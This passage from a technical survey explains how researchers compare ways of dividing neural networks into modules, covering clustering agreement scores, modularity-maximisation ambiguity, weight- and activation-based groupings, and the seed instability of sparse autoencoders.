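If we duplicated every unit and always kept each copy in the same module as its original, the score for A and C would rise to −0.071 and the score for A and B to 0.444, although the pattern of modules would be the same. *Normalised clustering accuracy* points out that the adjusted Rand index lacks this kind of scale invariance, so scores from networks of very different sizes aren't directly comparable.

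### Which kind of chance

"Random" can mean several things, and Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, derived the expected Rand index for three of them. Applying their formulas to the eight units gives quite different adjusted scores:

| What the random decompositions share with the real ones | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Number and sizes of modules | 0.364 | −0.167 |
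| Number of modules only | 0.426 | −0.143 |
| Nothing except the eight units | 0.144 | −0.711 |

There are 4,140 ways to partition eight units. A partition drawn at random puts, on average, 21% of pairs of units in the same module, compared with 43% in A and C. The last row therefore reflects both whether the observers put the same units together and whether their modules have typical sizes. Someone interested only in the first should use a baseline with matching module sizes.

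A baseline with fixed group sizes is less suitable when the method was free to choose the sizes. Gates and Ahn examined 400 runs of k-means on images of handwritten digits. Every run produced ten groups, as instructed, but the group sizes differed in almost every run. They recommend fixing only what the method fixes, and randomising only one decomposition when the other is a reference. They also showed that the choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion, by comparing an algorithm's groups with reference groups in 35 studies of gene activity in cancer. In seven studies, the algorithm did better than chance under the fixed-size baseline but worse than chance when only the number of groups was fixed. Three studies changed in the opposite direction.

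### Counting bits in each direction

The adjusted Rand index gives A and B a mediocre score without showing that one refines the other. Variation of information does show this, if one reports its two halves separately. Pick a unit at random and reveal its module in A. The conditional entropy H(B | A) is the average amount of information, in bits, still needed to identify its module in B. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. With N units in all, a_k units in module k of A, and n_km units in both module k of A and module m of B,

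H(B | A) = Σ (n_km / N) log₂(a_k / n_km),

where the sum runs over all modules that share at least one unit. Variation of information adds the two directions:

VI(A, B) = H(A | B) + H(B | A).

A unit in A's module {1, 2, 3, 4} could be in either {1, 2} or {3, 4} in B. The four overlaps between A and B each contain two units, so H(B | A) = 4 × (2/8) × log₂(4/2) = 1 bit. A unit's module in B determines its module in A, so H(A | B) = 4 × (2/8) × log₂(2/2) = 0. The total is 1 bit.

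A and C also have four overlaps of two units, but every module contains four units. Each direction comes to 4 × (2/8) × log₂(4/2) = 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits. If either direction is zero, one decomposition refines or equals the other, and if both are positive, the two cross-cut somewhere. Publishing only the total would hide this difference, because a refinement into very small modules can have a higher total than a mild cross-cut.

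Variation of information is zero when two decompositions match perfectly, and its largest possible value grows with the number of units. It needs a baseline, so an observer can compute its average over shuffled decompositions with the same module sizes and report that next to the real value.

### Counting moves and joins

Researchers who compare divisions of software often use MoJo distance, which Vassilios Tzerpos and Richard Holt introduced in 1999. It counts the steps needed to turn one partition into the other. A step either moves one unit to another module, which may be new, or joins two whole modules. If m(X → Y) is the smallest number of steps from X to Y, then

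MoJo(X, Y) = min{m(X → Y), m(Y → X)}.

Turning B into A takes two joins, but turning A into B takes four moves, because MoJo has no step for splitting a module and units 3, 4, 7 and 8 have to be moved out one at a time. The distance is the smaller number, 2. Turning A into C takes four moves in either direction, so their distance is 4. MoJo is therefore lenient towards refinements, which suits a maintainer who can easily merge modules that are too fine. A common variant, MoJoFM, counts steps in one direction only and converts the count to a percentage by dividing by the most steps any partition would need to reach the same target.

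### Modules that overlap

The formulas above all require partitions. In a neural network, one unit may belong to several modules, which makes the pair counts ambiguous because two units can share one module while only one of them belongs to another. The Omega index extends the adjusted Rand index to this case and equals it when both decompositions are partitions.

Gates, Wood and colleagues (2017), in *On comparing clusterings*, proposed element-centric similarity, which handles overlapping and nested modules as well as partitions. Imagine a walker who starts at unit i, picks one of its modules, jumps to a random unit in that module, and repeats. Before each step there is a 10% chance of returning to i instead. Let p_ij be the share of time that the walker spends at unit j in the long run under decomposition A, and q_ij the share under B. With α = 0.9, the chance of not returning, the similarity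 for unit i is

S_i = 1 − (1 / 2α) Σ_j |p_ij − q_ij|,

and the overall score is the average over all units.

For partitions, this simplifies to the number of units shared by the two modules containing i, divided by the size of the larger module. Unit 1 is in {1, 2, 3, 4} under A and {1, 2} under B, which gives 2/4 = 0.5. Under C it is in {1, 2, 5, 6}, which also shares two units with its module in A, so the result is again 2/4 = 0.5. Every other unit gives the same result, so element-centric similarity is 0.5 overall for both pairs and can't distinguish the refinement from the cross-cut here.

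Element-centric similarity has the advantage of giving each unit its own score. Gates and colleagues ran k-means 100 times on 1,797 handwritten digits and averaged each digit's scores across pairs of runs. The algorithm grouped the zeros consistently but kept changing where it put many of the threes and eights. An auditor could use the same calculation to find the units whose module depends on the random seed, and report the stable ones with more confidence.

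Gates and colleagues also tested older scores on 1,024 elements in 32 equal groups. Normalised mutual information, a popular score based on the same entropies as variation of information, rose when they increased the number of random groups in one decomposition. A version for overlapping groups fell to zero after they had shuffled only a little over half of the elements. The adjusted Rand index reaches zero for fully shuffled groups, which they consider a flaw because the number and sizes of the groups still match. Others want that behaviour, so this is a disagreement about what a score should measure.

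### Circuits and directions

Sometimes nobody has divided the whole network. Each observer reports a single circuit, a subset of the units and connections said to produce one behaviour. The Jaccard overlap of circuits S and T is the number of parts in both divided by the number in at least one:

J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|.

If one auditor reports units {1, 2, 3, 4} and another {1, 2, 5, 6}, the overlap is 2/6 = 0.33. If the second auditor reports only {1, 2}, it is 2/4 = 0.5, even though the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one. It helps to report what share of each circuit the other contains, which here would be 50% and 100%. (Papers on grouping data use the same name for a score that counts pairs of units, so the values are not interchangeable.)

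Size matters even more for circuits than for partitions. Two circuits that each contain a random 900 of a network's 1,000 connections will overlap by about 0.82, while two that each contain a random 10 will overlap by about 0.005. An overlap of 0.82 would be no better than chance for the large circuits but remarkable for the small ones, so the overlap between two circuits should be compared with the overlap between random circuits of the same size.

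Other methods produce directions instead of sets of units. A direction is a list of numbers, one per unit, that specifies how strongly each unit takes part. The cosine similarity of directions u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|). It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Mean maximum cosine similarity finds the best match in set E for each direction in set D, then averages:

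MMCS(D → E) = (1 / |D|) Σ_{d in D} max_{e in E} cos(d, e).

With two units, let D contain (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let E contain (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The best matches for D are 1 and 0.8, so the score, which is their average, is 0.9. If E also contained (−1, 0), the score from D to E would still be 0.9, but the score from E to D would fall to 0.6 because the best match for (−1, 0) is 0. The score should therefore be computed both ways. Several directions in D can share one best match in E. An average of 0.7 might mean that all the matches are mediocre or that half are perfect and the rest poor.

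The baseline again depends on size, since a larger set gives more chances for a close match by luck. A random direction's best match among 10,000 other random directions has a cosine of about 0.12 in a space of 1,000 units, and about 0.37 in a space of 100 units.

| Measure | Suitable for | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted Rand index | partitions | 0.364 | −0.167 |
| Variation of information | partitions, especially to detect refinement | 0 + 1 bits | 1 + 1 bits |
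| MoJo distance | partitions, mostly of software | 2 steps | 4 steps |
| Element-centric similarity | partitions, overlapping or nested modules | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jaccard overlap | two circuits | – | – |
| Mean maximum cosine similarity | two sets of directions | – | – |

### Why an algorithm does not remove the observer

If people disagree about the modules, it is tempting to let an algorithm decide. Jon Kleinberg's impossibility theorem of 2002 shows one limit of this plan. It concerns algorithms that receive the distances between points and return a partition. For a neural network, the distance could be how differently two units respond to the same inputs. Kleinberg asked for three properties:

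- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number does not change the result.
- Richness: every partition is the result for some set of distances.
- Consistency: shrinking distances inside the modules and stretching distances between them does not change the result.

No algorithm has all three properties. Suppose an algorithm returns A for some distances and B for others, as richness requires. By consistency, it must return A whenever the distances inside A's modules are small enough and those between them are large enough, and the same goes for B. If the two units of each pair in B are extremely close together, the two pairs within each module of A are moderately close, and the two modules of A are far apart, then with suitable distances the algorithm has to return A. Multiplying all the distances by a large number moves the pairs far from each other but leaves the units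 inside each pair close enough that the algorithm has to return B, which violates scale invariance.

An algorithm can have any two of the properties, and the choice depends on what the observer needs. Joining the closest points until a fixed number of modules remains loses richness. Joining them until the gaps exceed a fixed distance loses scale invariance, and someone has to choose that distance, as Simon's chemists have to choose ε.

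Shai Ben-David and Margareta Ackerman replied in 2008 that the impossibility came from Kleinberg's formulation. They put the requirements on a measure of how good a partition is, instead of on the algorithm that returns one. Under their version of consistency, shrinking distances within A's groups and stretching distances between them must not lower A's score. B's score may rise even more, so the best partition can change. They showed that their requirements are compatible and gave several measures that meet them. Both results are correct, because a requirement on measures is different from one on algorithms. But several measures qualify, and they need not favour the same partition, so an observer still has to choose a measure.

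Choosing a measure doesn't guarantee a single answer either. The most popular one for networks is modularity, which compares the links inside each module with the number expected if the links were random. For a network with m links,

Q = Σ_i [e_i / m − (d_i / 2m)²],

where e_i is the number of links inside module i and d_i counts the link ends attached to its units. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, examined a ring of 24 groups. Each group has five units, all linked to each other, and a single link joins it to the next group. Most people would call each group a module, and that partition scores 0.8674. Merging the groups into 12 neighbouring pairs scores higher, at 0.8712.

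There are two ways to pair neighbours around the ring: 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on, or 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and so on. By symmetry they have exactly the same modularity, but each pair in one is split between two pairs in the other. Their variation of information is 1 bit in each direction, and their adjusted Rand index is only 0.40. Two observers could run the same algorithm on the same network, both reach the highest modularity, and report these two different answers. Merging some of the pairs and leaving others separate gives thousands more partitions with modularity between 0.8674 and 0.8712.

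Good and colleagues show that this problem gets worse as networks become more modular. With k weakly connected groups of similar size, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 2/k², or 0.005 for 20 groups. There are at least 2^(k−1) ways to merge groups, which is 524,288 for k = 20. Many of these score badly (putting everything in one module scores 0), but the number of high-scoring ones can grow exponentially with k.

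Good and colleagues found the same problem in real data from the network of chemical reactions in the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*. Its high-scoring partitions differed even in their largest modules. When they kept the nine largest modules of each partition and grouped the rest together, the average variation of information fell by only 0.05%. Almost half of the variation of information came from the two largest modules. They also warn that algorithms that always return the same partition hide the alternatives. Rerunning such an algorithm with new seeds would show perfect agreement, so an auditor who uses one should also look for other partitions with nearly the same score.

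Adding a setting for preferred module size does not solve the problem. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) found that the method tends to merge small groups and break up large ones, and that avoiding both errors at once seems practically impossible. The modules also depend on how units are linked. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, maximised modularity for the same units and got different modules depending on whether they linked units by their inputs or by their effects.

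Researchers often judge which algorithm is right by comparing the modules each one finds with known labels. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, argue that this mistakes labels for ground truth. Their main example is a karate club with 34 members that split into two factions after a dispute. Researchers regularly test algorithms by whether they recover the factions from a record of who socialised with whom. But under one standard statistical model, the best division into two groups separates leaders from followers, and the division into factions is second best. A variant of the model that allows for some members having more contacts than others favours a division closer to the factions. The variant therefore scores better when the factions are used as labels, but the original model might have scored better on the same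 network if the labels had recorded who the club's officers were.

A poor match with labels therefore has at least four possible explanations. The labels may have nothing to do with the network's structure, the labels and the modules may reflect different aspects of that structure, the network may have no modules, or the algorithm may have failed. *Community detection in networks* (2014) compared the modules found by popular algorithms with labels on a collection of networks and found a poor match for every method. This result alone doesn't show which explanations apply. The same is true of the low scores algorithms received when researchers tested them against the packages of Java programs.

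Peel and colleagues also prove that the links of a network never determine a unique set of true groups, because different processes with different groups can produce the same links, just as Parnas's two decompositions could produce the same executable. They further prove that all algorithms have the same average accuracy over all possible problems. That average gives equal weight to problems nobody will ever meet, so some algorithms can still be better than others in practice. Peel and colleagues accept that one method can be best for a restricted class of networks. To choose a method on that basis, an observer has to know which class a network belongs to, and for a trained neural network nobody has a record of the true groups to check against.

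## Grouping a network's neurons into modules

To group a network's neurons into modules, a researcher has to choose what links two neurons, such as the weight between them, the inputs they both respond to, or the outputs they both affect. The researcher also has to choose a method for forming groups and a test of whether the groups mean anything. Researchers have tried many combinations of these choices since 2017, mostly on image classifiers that are small by current standards.

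### Linking units by their weights

Weights are a natural starting point because the observer doesn't have to choose any test inputs. But most algorithms for finding groups look for points with many links among themselves, and neurons in the same layer of a simple network have no links to each other. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) therefore groups neurons in a layer that have similar links to the layers on either side.

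Their method discards every weight whose absolute value is below a threshold and treats the remaining weights as equal links. It assumes that each group has its own probabilities of receiving links from each unit in the previous layer and of sending links to each unit in the next. It then alternates between assigning units to the groups that best explain their links and re-estimating the probabilities. The observer must choose the threshold and the number of groups.

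One way to test such a method is to use data whose structure is already known. *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, trained a network on synthetic data with a structure of three independent networks, each with two hidden layers of 15 units. It then deleted the weights with absolute values of one or less, and the method found three groups that matched the three networks. A method that failed this test would be of little use, but the test is easy, because fully independent parts are far more separate than the parts anyone expects to find in an ordinary network.

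*Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018) warned that the results of these earlier methods may change greatly with the number of groups, and that the methods provide no way to determine the best number. The new method describes each hidden unit by a list of its correlations with each input and each output, instead of using weights as links. It then groups the units with Ward's method, a standard way of building a hierarchy, which starts with every unit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups, until one group remains.

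In a network that recognised handwritten digits, one of the four coarsest groups of neurons responded to dark pixels where a 6 would be drawn and light pixels where a 7 would be. Its activity correlated positively with the output for "6" and negatively with the output for "7".

The hierarchy resolves some disagreements between observers. If one stops at four groups and another at sixteen, each of the sixteen groups lies within one of the four, provided both observers use the same correlations and the same rule for merging. Watanabe concedes that there is no way to determine which rule gives the best result, because nobody can state mathematically how interpretable a result is.

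### Cutting as little weight as possible

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, returned to the weights but kept their sizes. They treated the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a link and looked for modules that could span several layers, with strong links inside and weak links between. Their score for a division into modules X₁ to X_k is the normalised cut:

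n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i).

Here W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave module i, and vol(X_i) is the sum of each unit's total link strength over all units in the module. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a module's link strength that leaves the module. Suppose four units form a chain in which the links 1–2 and 3–4 have strength 3 and the link 2–3 has strength 1. The modules {1, 2} and {3, 4} each have a volume of 3 + 4 = 7 and one outgoing link of strength 1, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29 and the average share is 14%. Dividing the same chain into {1, 4} and {2, 3} gives an n-cut of 6/6 + 6/8 = 1.75 and an average share of 88%.

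Finding the division with the lowest n-cut takes too long for all but tiny networks, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem. It computes k eigenvectors of a matrix built from the link strengths, uses them to give every unit k coordinates, and groups the resulting points with k-means. K-means starts from random positions, so the seed can affect the grouping. Filan and colleagues found the clustering less stable for large networks and used 100 random starts instead of the usual 10.

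A network can have a low n-cut just because some weights are much larger than others. To rule this out, they randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network the same way and compared the scores. In one experiment, they trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units on handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) or small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). They also pruned the networks by removing the smallest weights until 90% were gone. Half of the networks were trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. The table shows their n-cuts for four modules, converted to the average share of link strength that leaves a module.

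| Training | Trained networks | Shuffled networks | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 50% | 51% | 7 of 10 |
| Digits, with dropout | 46% | 51% | 10 of 10 |
| Clothes | 47% | 50% | 10 of 10 |
| Clothes, with dropout | 43% | 50% | 10 of 10 |

Training made a small difference that chance can't easily explain. Nearly half of a typical module's link strength still goes to other modules, so the networks are far from Simon's nearly decomposable systems. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), called them "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

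The results also varied with the network and the settings. With two modules instead of four, no pruned network did significantly better than its shuffles. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, gave mixed results. A medium-sized network trained on small photographs usually did no better than its shuffles unless it had both dropout and pruning. Six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, all did better than at least 99 of 100 shuffles.

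An experiment in the 2020 version gives a reason to doubt that the modules correspond to parts of the task. The researchers trained ten networks to memorise random labels for 3,000 images of random dots, a task with no meaningful sub-tasks for modules to perform. All ten ended up with a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffles, and on average 47% of link strength left a module, the same as for networks trained on clothes without dropout. Ten more networks, whose dropout kept them from memorising the labels, mostly showed no significant clustering. So this kind of structure seems to come from learning, but not necessarily from learning anything that a person would recognise as a part of the task.

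The comparison with shuffles also measures only how low an n-cut the algorithm can find. Two quite different divisions could have nearly the same n-cut, as happens with the modularity score, and both n-cuts could be lower than any found for the shuffles.

### Testing what the groups do

A follow-up paper, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021), tested whether such groups were related to function. The researchers linked units either by their weights or by how closely their activations rose and fell together. They then split each group by layer and compared every piece with 19 random sets of the same number of units from the same layer.

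A piece counted as important if removing it hurt the network's performance more than removing random sets of units did, and as coherent if its units tended to respond to the same features of the input. Pieces were important more often than chance would produce, but not always more important on average. This can happen if a few pieces matter a great deal while a typical one matters no more than a random set. The pieces were reliably more coherent than random sets, but only for features other than the class label. For example, a piece's units might all respond to some texture without all responding to one class, such as "dog" or "truck".

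Even groups found from the weights alone passed these tests, which is useful for an observer who has the weights but no suitable test inputs. The tests can identify individual groups worth a closer look, but they do not show that the boundaries are correct, since a group could be better than random sets and still be worse than a group with slightly different members.

Lange and colleagues note that even extremely sparse connections between modules do not always guarantee that the modules process information separately. But very sparse connections can lead parts of a network to specialise, as the title of the paper they cite indicates: Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman's *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021).

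In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber started from the function instead. They kept a trained network's weights fixed and learned a mask for one sub-task at a time. A mask switches each weight on or off, and the weights left on are the module for that sub-task. Comparing masks shows whether different sub-tasks use different weights, and whether the same operation uses the same weights wherever the network needs it. Csordás and colleagues found that common networks often don't reuse the same weights for the same operation. An observer who lists functions may therefore count one module where an observer who looks at weights counts two. Someone must also name the sub-tasks before the search begins, much as Exman's analyst has to choose the rows of the matrix.

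### Eight definitions of similar units

Lange and colleagues compared definitions of a module by applying several to the same networks. They trained 270 small networks on MNIST, nine for each of 30 training settings. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units and ten outputs, one per digit. They discarded the 21 networks with less than 80% accuracy, leaving 249, and added 500 untrained networks as a control.

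They defined the similarity of two units in a layer in four ways:

| Measure | Two units are similar if | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | their activations vary together across images | upstream |
| Input sensitivity | the same small changes to the pixels affect both | upstream |
| Output sensitivity | small changes in their activations affect the same outputs | downstream |
| Loss Hessian | the effect of one on the network's error depends on the activation of the other | downstream |

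For example, if h_i(x) is the activation of unit i on image x, h̄_i is its average over K images, and L is the network's error on an image, the first and last measures are

S_ij(covariance) = |Σ_x (h_i(x) − h̄_i)(h_j(x) − h̄_j)| / (K − 1)

S_ij(Hessian) = |Σ_x ∂²L / ∂h_i ∂h_j| / K.

Each measure also has a normalised version, which divides S_ij by the square root of S_ii S_jj so that a few highly active units don't dominate. This makes eight measures in all.

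An invented example shows how upstream and downstream measures can lead to different modules. Units 1 and 2 both respond to a loop at the top of the image, and units 3 and 4 both respond to a long vertical stroke. Units 1 and 3 raise the output for "9", while units 2 and 4 lower the output for "5". An upstream observer groups the units by what they respond to and finds {1, 2} and {3, 4}. A downstream observer groups them by their effect on the output and finds {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Both observers describe the units correctly, even though each module in one grouping contains one unit from each module in the other.

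Lange and colleagues found modules by maximising the modularity score Q, using similarities between units in place of links. The search determined the number of modules, which rarely exceeded six for a layer of 64 units. The researchers caution that the baseline in Q comes from the theory of random links and may not correctly represent how similar units would be by chance.

They then used element-centric similarity to compare the modules that different measures found in the same layer of the same network, so any disagreement came from the definition of similarity or from the search for the highest Q. The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other, as did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Other agreement scores gave similar results, and normalising made little difference overall.

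These are averages over all training settings, and agreement varied with the amount of regularisation, a general term for techniques such as dropout or penalties on large weights. With little regularisation, even the upstream measures agreed little with each other, and their agreement became strong only as regularisation increased. A large penalty on the absolute size of the weights also produced moderate agreement between the upstream measures and the unnormalised downstream measures.

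Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in the untrained networks, so it is weak evidence of what the networks learned. Output sensitivity and the Hessian can be expected to agree because both depend on J, the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the units in a layer. Output sensitivity averages JᵀJ over the images. In a network whose units turn negative sums into zero, the Hessian averages JᵀMJ at almost every point, where M holds the second derivatives of the error with respect to the outputs. The two measures therefore lack the independence that Wimsatt required before treating agreement as evidence. Agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training. The gap between the families was present before training, and training narrowed it slightly.

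### Why dropout raised the modularity score

Dropout raised Q more than any other technique Lange and colleagues tried, especially under the upstream measures. They had predicted that it would lower Q by spreading each function over many units. The number of modules hardly changed, but the units within each module became near-copies of each other. A likely reason is that when training switches off one unit, a copy can still supply the same information to the next layer.

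Copies raise Q by increasing the share of total similarity that lies inside modules. For example, four units might form two modules of two, with a similarity of 0.5 inside each module and 0.2 between units of different modules. The two pairs inside modules contribute 1.0 of a total similarity of 1.8, and the share expected by chance is 0.5, so Q, the difference between the two shares, is 1.0/1.8 − 0.5 = 0.06. If the units in each module become exact copies of each other, the similarity inside rises to 1 and Q almost quadruples to 2.0/2.8 − 0.5 = 0.21, although the modules have the same members.

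Lange and colleagues point out that this has little to do with the ordinary meaning of "module". A set of near-copies provides backup, but dividing a program into ten copies of one function would be poor design. They suggest that the same effect may explain why dropout made networks more clusterable in Filan and colleagues' experiments. If so, the largest differences in the table of link strengths partly reflect redundancy rather than a division of labour. An auditor who sees a high Q should therefore check whether the units in a module do different parts of a job or all do the same thing.

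### One module for each output

Engineers often have a more practical reason to divide a network. Someone with a classifier for the digits 0 to 9 may want to reuse the part that recognises 7s or replace the part that recognises 3s. To make this possible, Rangeet Pan and Hridesh Rajan divided classifiers into one module per output class in *On decomposing a deep neural network into modules* (2020). They extended the approach to convolutional networks in 2022, and Imtiaz and colleagues adapted it to recurrent networks, which process sequences, in 2023.

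The choice of classes determines what each module is for, but two engineers can still disagree about which units belong to the module for 7s. Researchers mostly judged these decompositions by whether the modules together were as accurate on test data as the original network. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, object that two classifiers with similar accuracy can still disagree on many borderline inputs, where a small change to the input would alter the answer.

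They propose a stricter test, which they call a contract, with three conditions:

- On borderline inputs, the combined modules may give a different answer from the original network in at most 10% of cases. An input counts as borderline if the gap between the network's two highest class scores is among the smallest 20%.
- No two modules may have a Jaccard overlap above 0.5.
- Every module must leave out at least 30% of the original units.

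The first condition alone would allow a full copy of the network for every class, and the other two alone would allow modules that give wrong answers.

To build the modules, Lee and colleagues make one copy of the network per class, keep the weights fixed and learn a mask that switches off half of the units. They train the masks partly on artificial borderline inputs. They make each one by altering an input until the network's answer changes, then repeatedly halving the distance between the versions on either side of the change. Together, the modules predict the class with the highest score.

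The main tests used BERT-small, a small language network, on two sets of texts, DBPedia-14 (14 topics) and AG News (four topics). For comparison, Lee and colleagues also tried existing pruning methods on DBPedia-14.

| Data and method | Disagreement on borderline inputs (limit 0.10) | Largest overlap (limit 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14, learned masks | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| DBPedia-14, learned masks that start from the size of the weights | 0.13 | 0.92 |
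| DBPedia-14, pruning of single weights (Wanda) | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| DBPedia-14, pruning of whole units (Wanda) | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| DBPedia-14, pruning of whole units (mutual information) | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| AG News, learned masks | 0.21 | 0.40 |

Only the first row passes. Pruning single weights preserved almost every answer, but the 14 modules it produced were nearly identical. The image classifiers ResNet-34 and DeiT-small also failed on small photographs. Learned masks made their modules distinct enough but changed too many borderline answers.

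Lee and colleagues conclude that language networks of this type can be decomposed, while the image networks are hard to decompose because their classes share many features. The evidence for such a broad contrast is weak, because one of the two language tests failed and the tests that differ in architecture also differ in data and number of classes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell why the AG News test failed when the DBPedia-14 test passed.

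They also describe decompositionality as a property of the network, not of the procedure. A pass does show that a suitable decomposition exists, but a network can also fail because the search missed one. The first two rows of the table illustrate this, since they use the same network and data and differ only in how the masks were initialized. The result also depends on the limits chosen. AG News would have passed with a limit of 25% on borderline disagreement, even after Lee and colleagues' correction for sampling error.

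The pass doesn't guarantee that each module will work reliably when an engineer reuses it alone. The best module on DBPedia-14 differed from the original on about 2% of borderline inputs, but the worst differed on 51%. The combined answers stayed accurate because other modules could compensate for the worst module's errors, which they can't do when an engineer uses it alone. The contract also doesn't require a second run with another seed to produce similar masks, so two engineers could both satisfy it with different units in the module for the same class.

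### Matching the definition to the question

The auditor in the invented example wanted to know what makes a language model refuse dangerous requests, but grouped units by the kinds of request they respond to. That is an upstream grouping, and the auditor's question is about the units' effects. Some units that respond to dangerous requests may not contribute to the refusal, and some that produce the refusal may also respond to harmless requests. The auditor should group units by their effect on the refusal, or at least remove each group and see whether the refusals stop.

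| What the observer wants to know | What should link units | A check to run |
|---|---|---|
| Which units respond to the same kinds of input? | Covariance or input sensitivity | Repeat with different inputs |
| Which units affect the same outputs? | Output sensitivity or the loss Hessian | Compare with an untrained network, then remove the group |
| Where are the connections between parts weakest? | Weights | Compare with shuffled weights and report the share of link strength that leaves each module |
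| Which parts does one class or sub-task need? | A mask learned for that class or sub-task | Test borderline inputs and each module on its own |

Every row of the table should include a rerun with new seeds. Lange and colleagues expect the mismatch between upstream and downstream modules to hold beyond their experiments, but they admit that digit recognition may have no meaningful modular solution. An auditor can measure the mismatch in a larger model by computing both groupings for the same layer, scoring their agreement, and repeating the comparison on an untrained copy.

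## Learning the parts from activations or from weights

The groups in the previous section consist of whole units or of existing weights switched on or off. Such groups are a poor starting point if a unit is polysemantic, meaning that it does several jobs. A unit might respond to both legal citations and computer code. No short description would fit it, and an auditor who removed it to study one job would disturb the other. Grouping units does not separate their jobs, so researchers have tried to learn smaller parts, first from a network's activations and more recently from its weights.

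### More features than units

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction instead of its own unit. For example, a layer with two units could represent three features by using directions 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

All three features affect the first unit and two of them affect the second, so neither unit has a single meaning. The next layer can still tell the features apart. It reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. If only feature 1 is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87)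 and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features appear at half strength. Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. Nelson Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with a small network that had to reconstruct its inputs after passing them through a layer with fewer units than inputs.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that an analyst trains to find such directions. The analyst picks a place in a language model, such as the output of one layer, runs the model on a large amount of text, and records the activations for each token (a word or a piece of one). Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out the standard equations. The SAE's encoder turns a list of activations x into a longer list f:

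f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc).

Its decoder then turns f back into an approximation of x:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each number in f is the activity of one latent, and each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is the direction it stands for. The function σ allows no negative values and sets most latents to zero. The SAE therefore describes x as a constant plus a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by the activity of its latent. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce

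loss = |x − x̂|² + λ S(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using many latents, and the number λ sets its weight.

In the two-unit layer, an SAE with three latents could use the three feature directions in both its encoder and its decoder. It would encode (1, 0) as the latent values 1, 0 and 0, and decode these back into (1, 0). An analyst could then label the first latent by reading the texts that activate it.

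Before training, the analyst has to make several choices:

- The dictionary size is the number of latents. It is usually larger than the number of units, and some SAEs have millions of latents.
- The sparsity rule determines how the SAE keeps most latents at zero. The original rule turns negative values into zero and adds the sum of the remaining values to the loss (the L1 penalty). The TopK rule has no penalty and keeps only the k most active latents for each token. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.
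- The seed fixes the random starting values of the encoder and decoder.

The dictionary size can change what a latent stands for, even in the two-unit layer. If the SAE has three latents and keeps only the most active one, it cannot reconstruct the activations for features 1 and 2 together. A fourth latent with the direction (0.5, 0.87) would reconstruct them exactly, but it would stand for a combination of two features that the network represents separately.

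### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the random seed affects the features an SAE learns. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Latents have no natural order, so the researchers had to pair them before comparing them. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Chance would produce far lower similarities in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

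Only 42% of the latents were shared. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated description predicted well where it would be active. Its partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and their average cosine similarity was only 0.10. On average, latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions, but many with good descriptions appeared in only one run.

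Training more SAEs with different seeds only slowly reduces the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The curve that best fits these results levels off above zero, so more runs would probably keep producing latents that no earlier run had found. An auditor who trains one SAE and finds no latent for a dangerous topic can't conclude that another run would have none.

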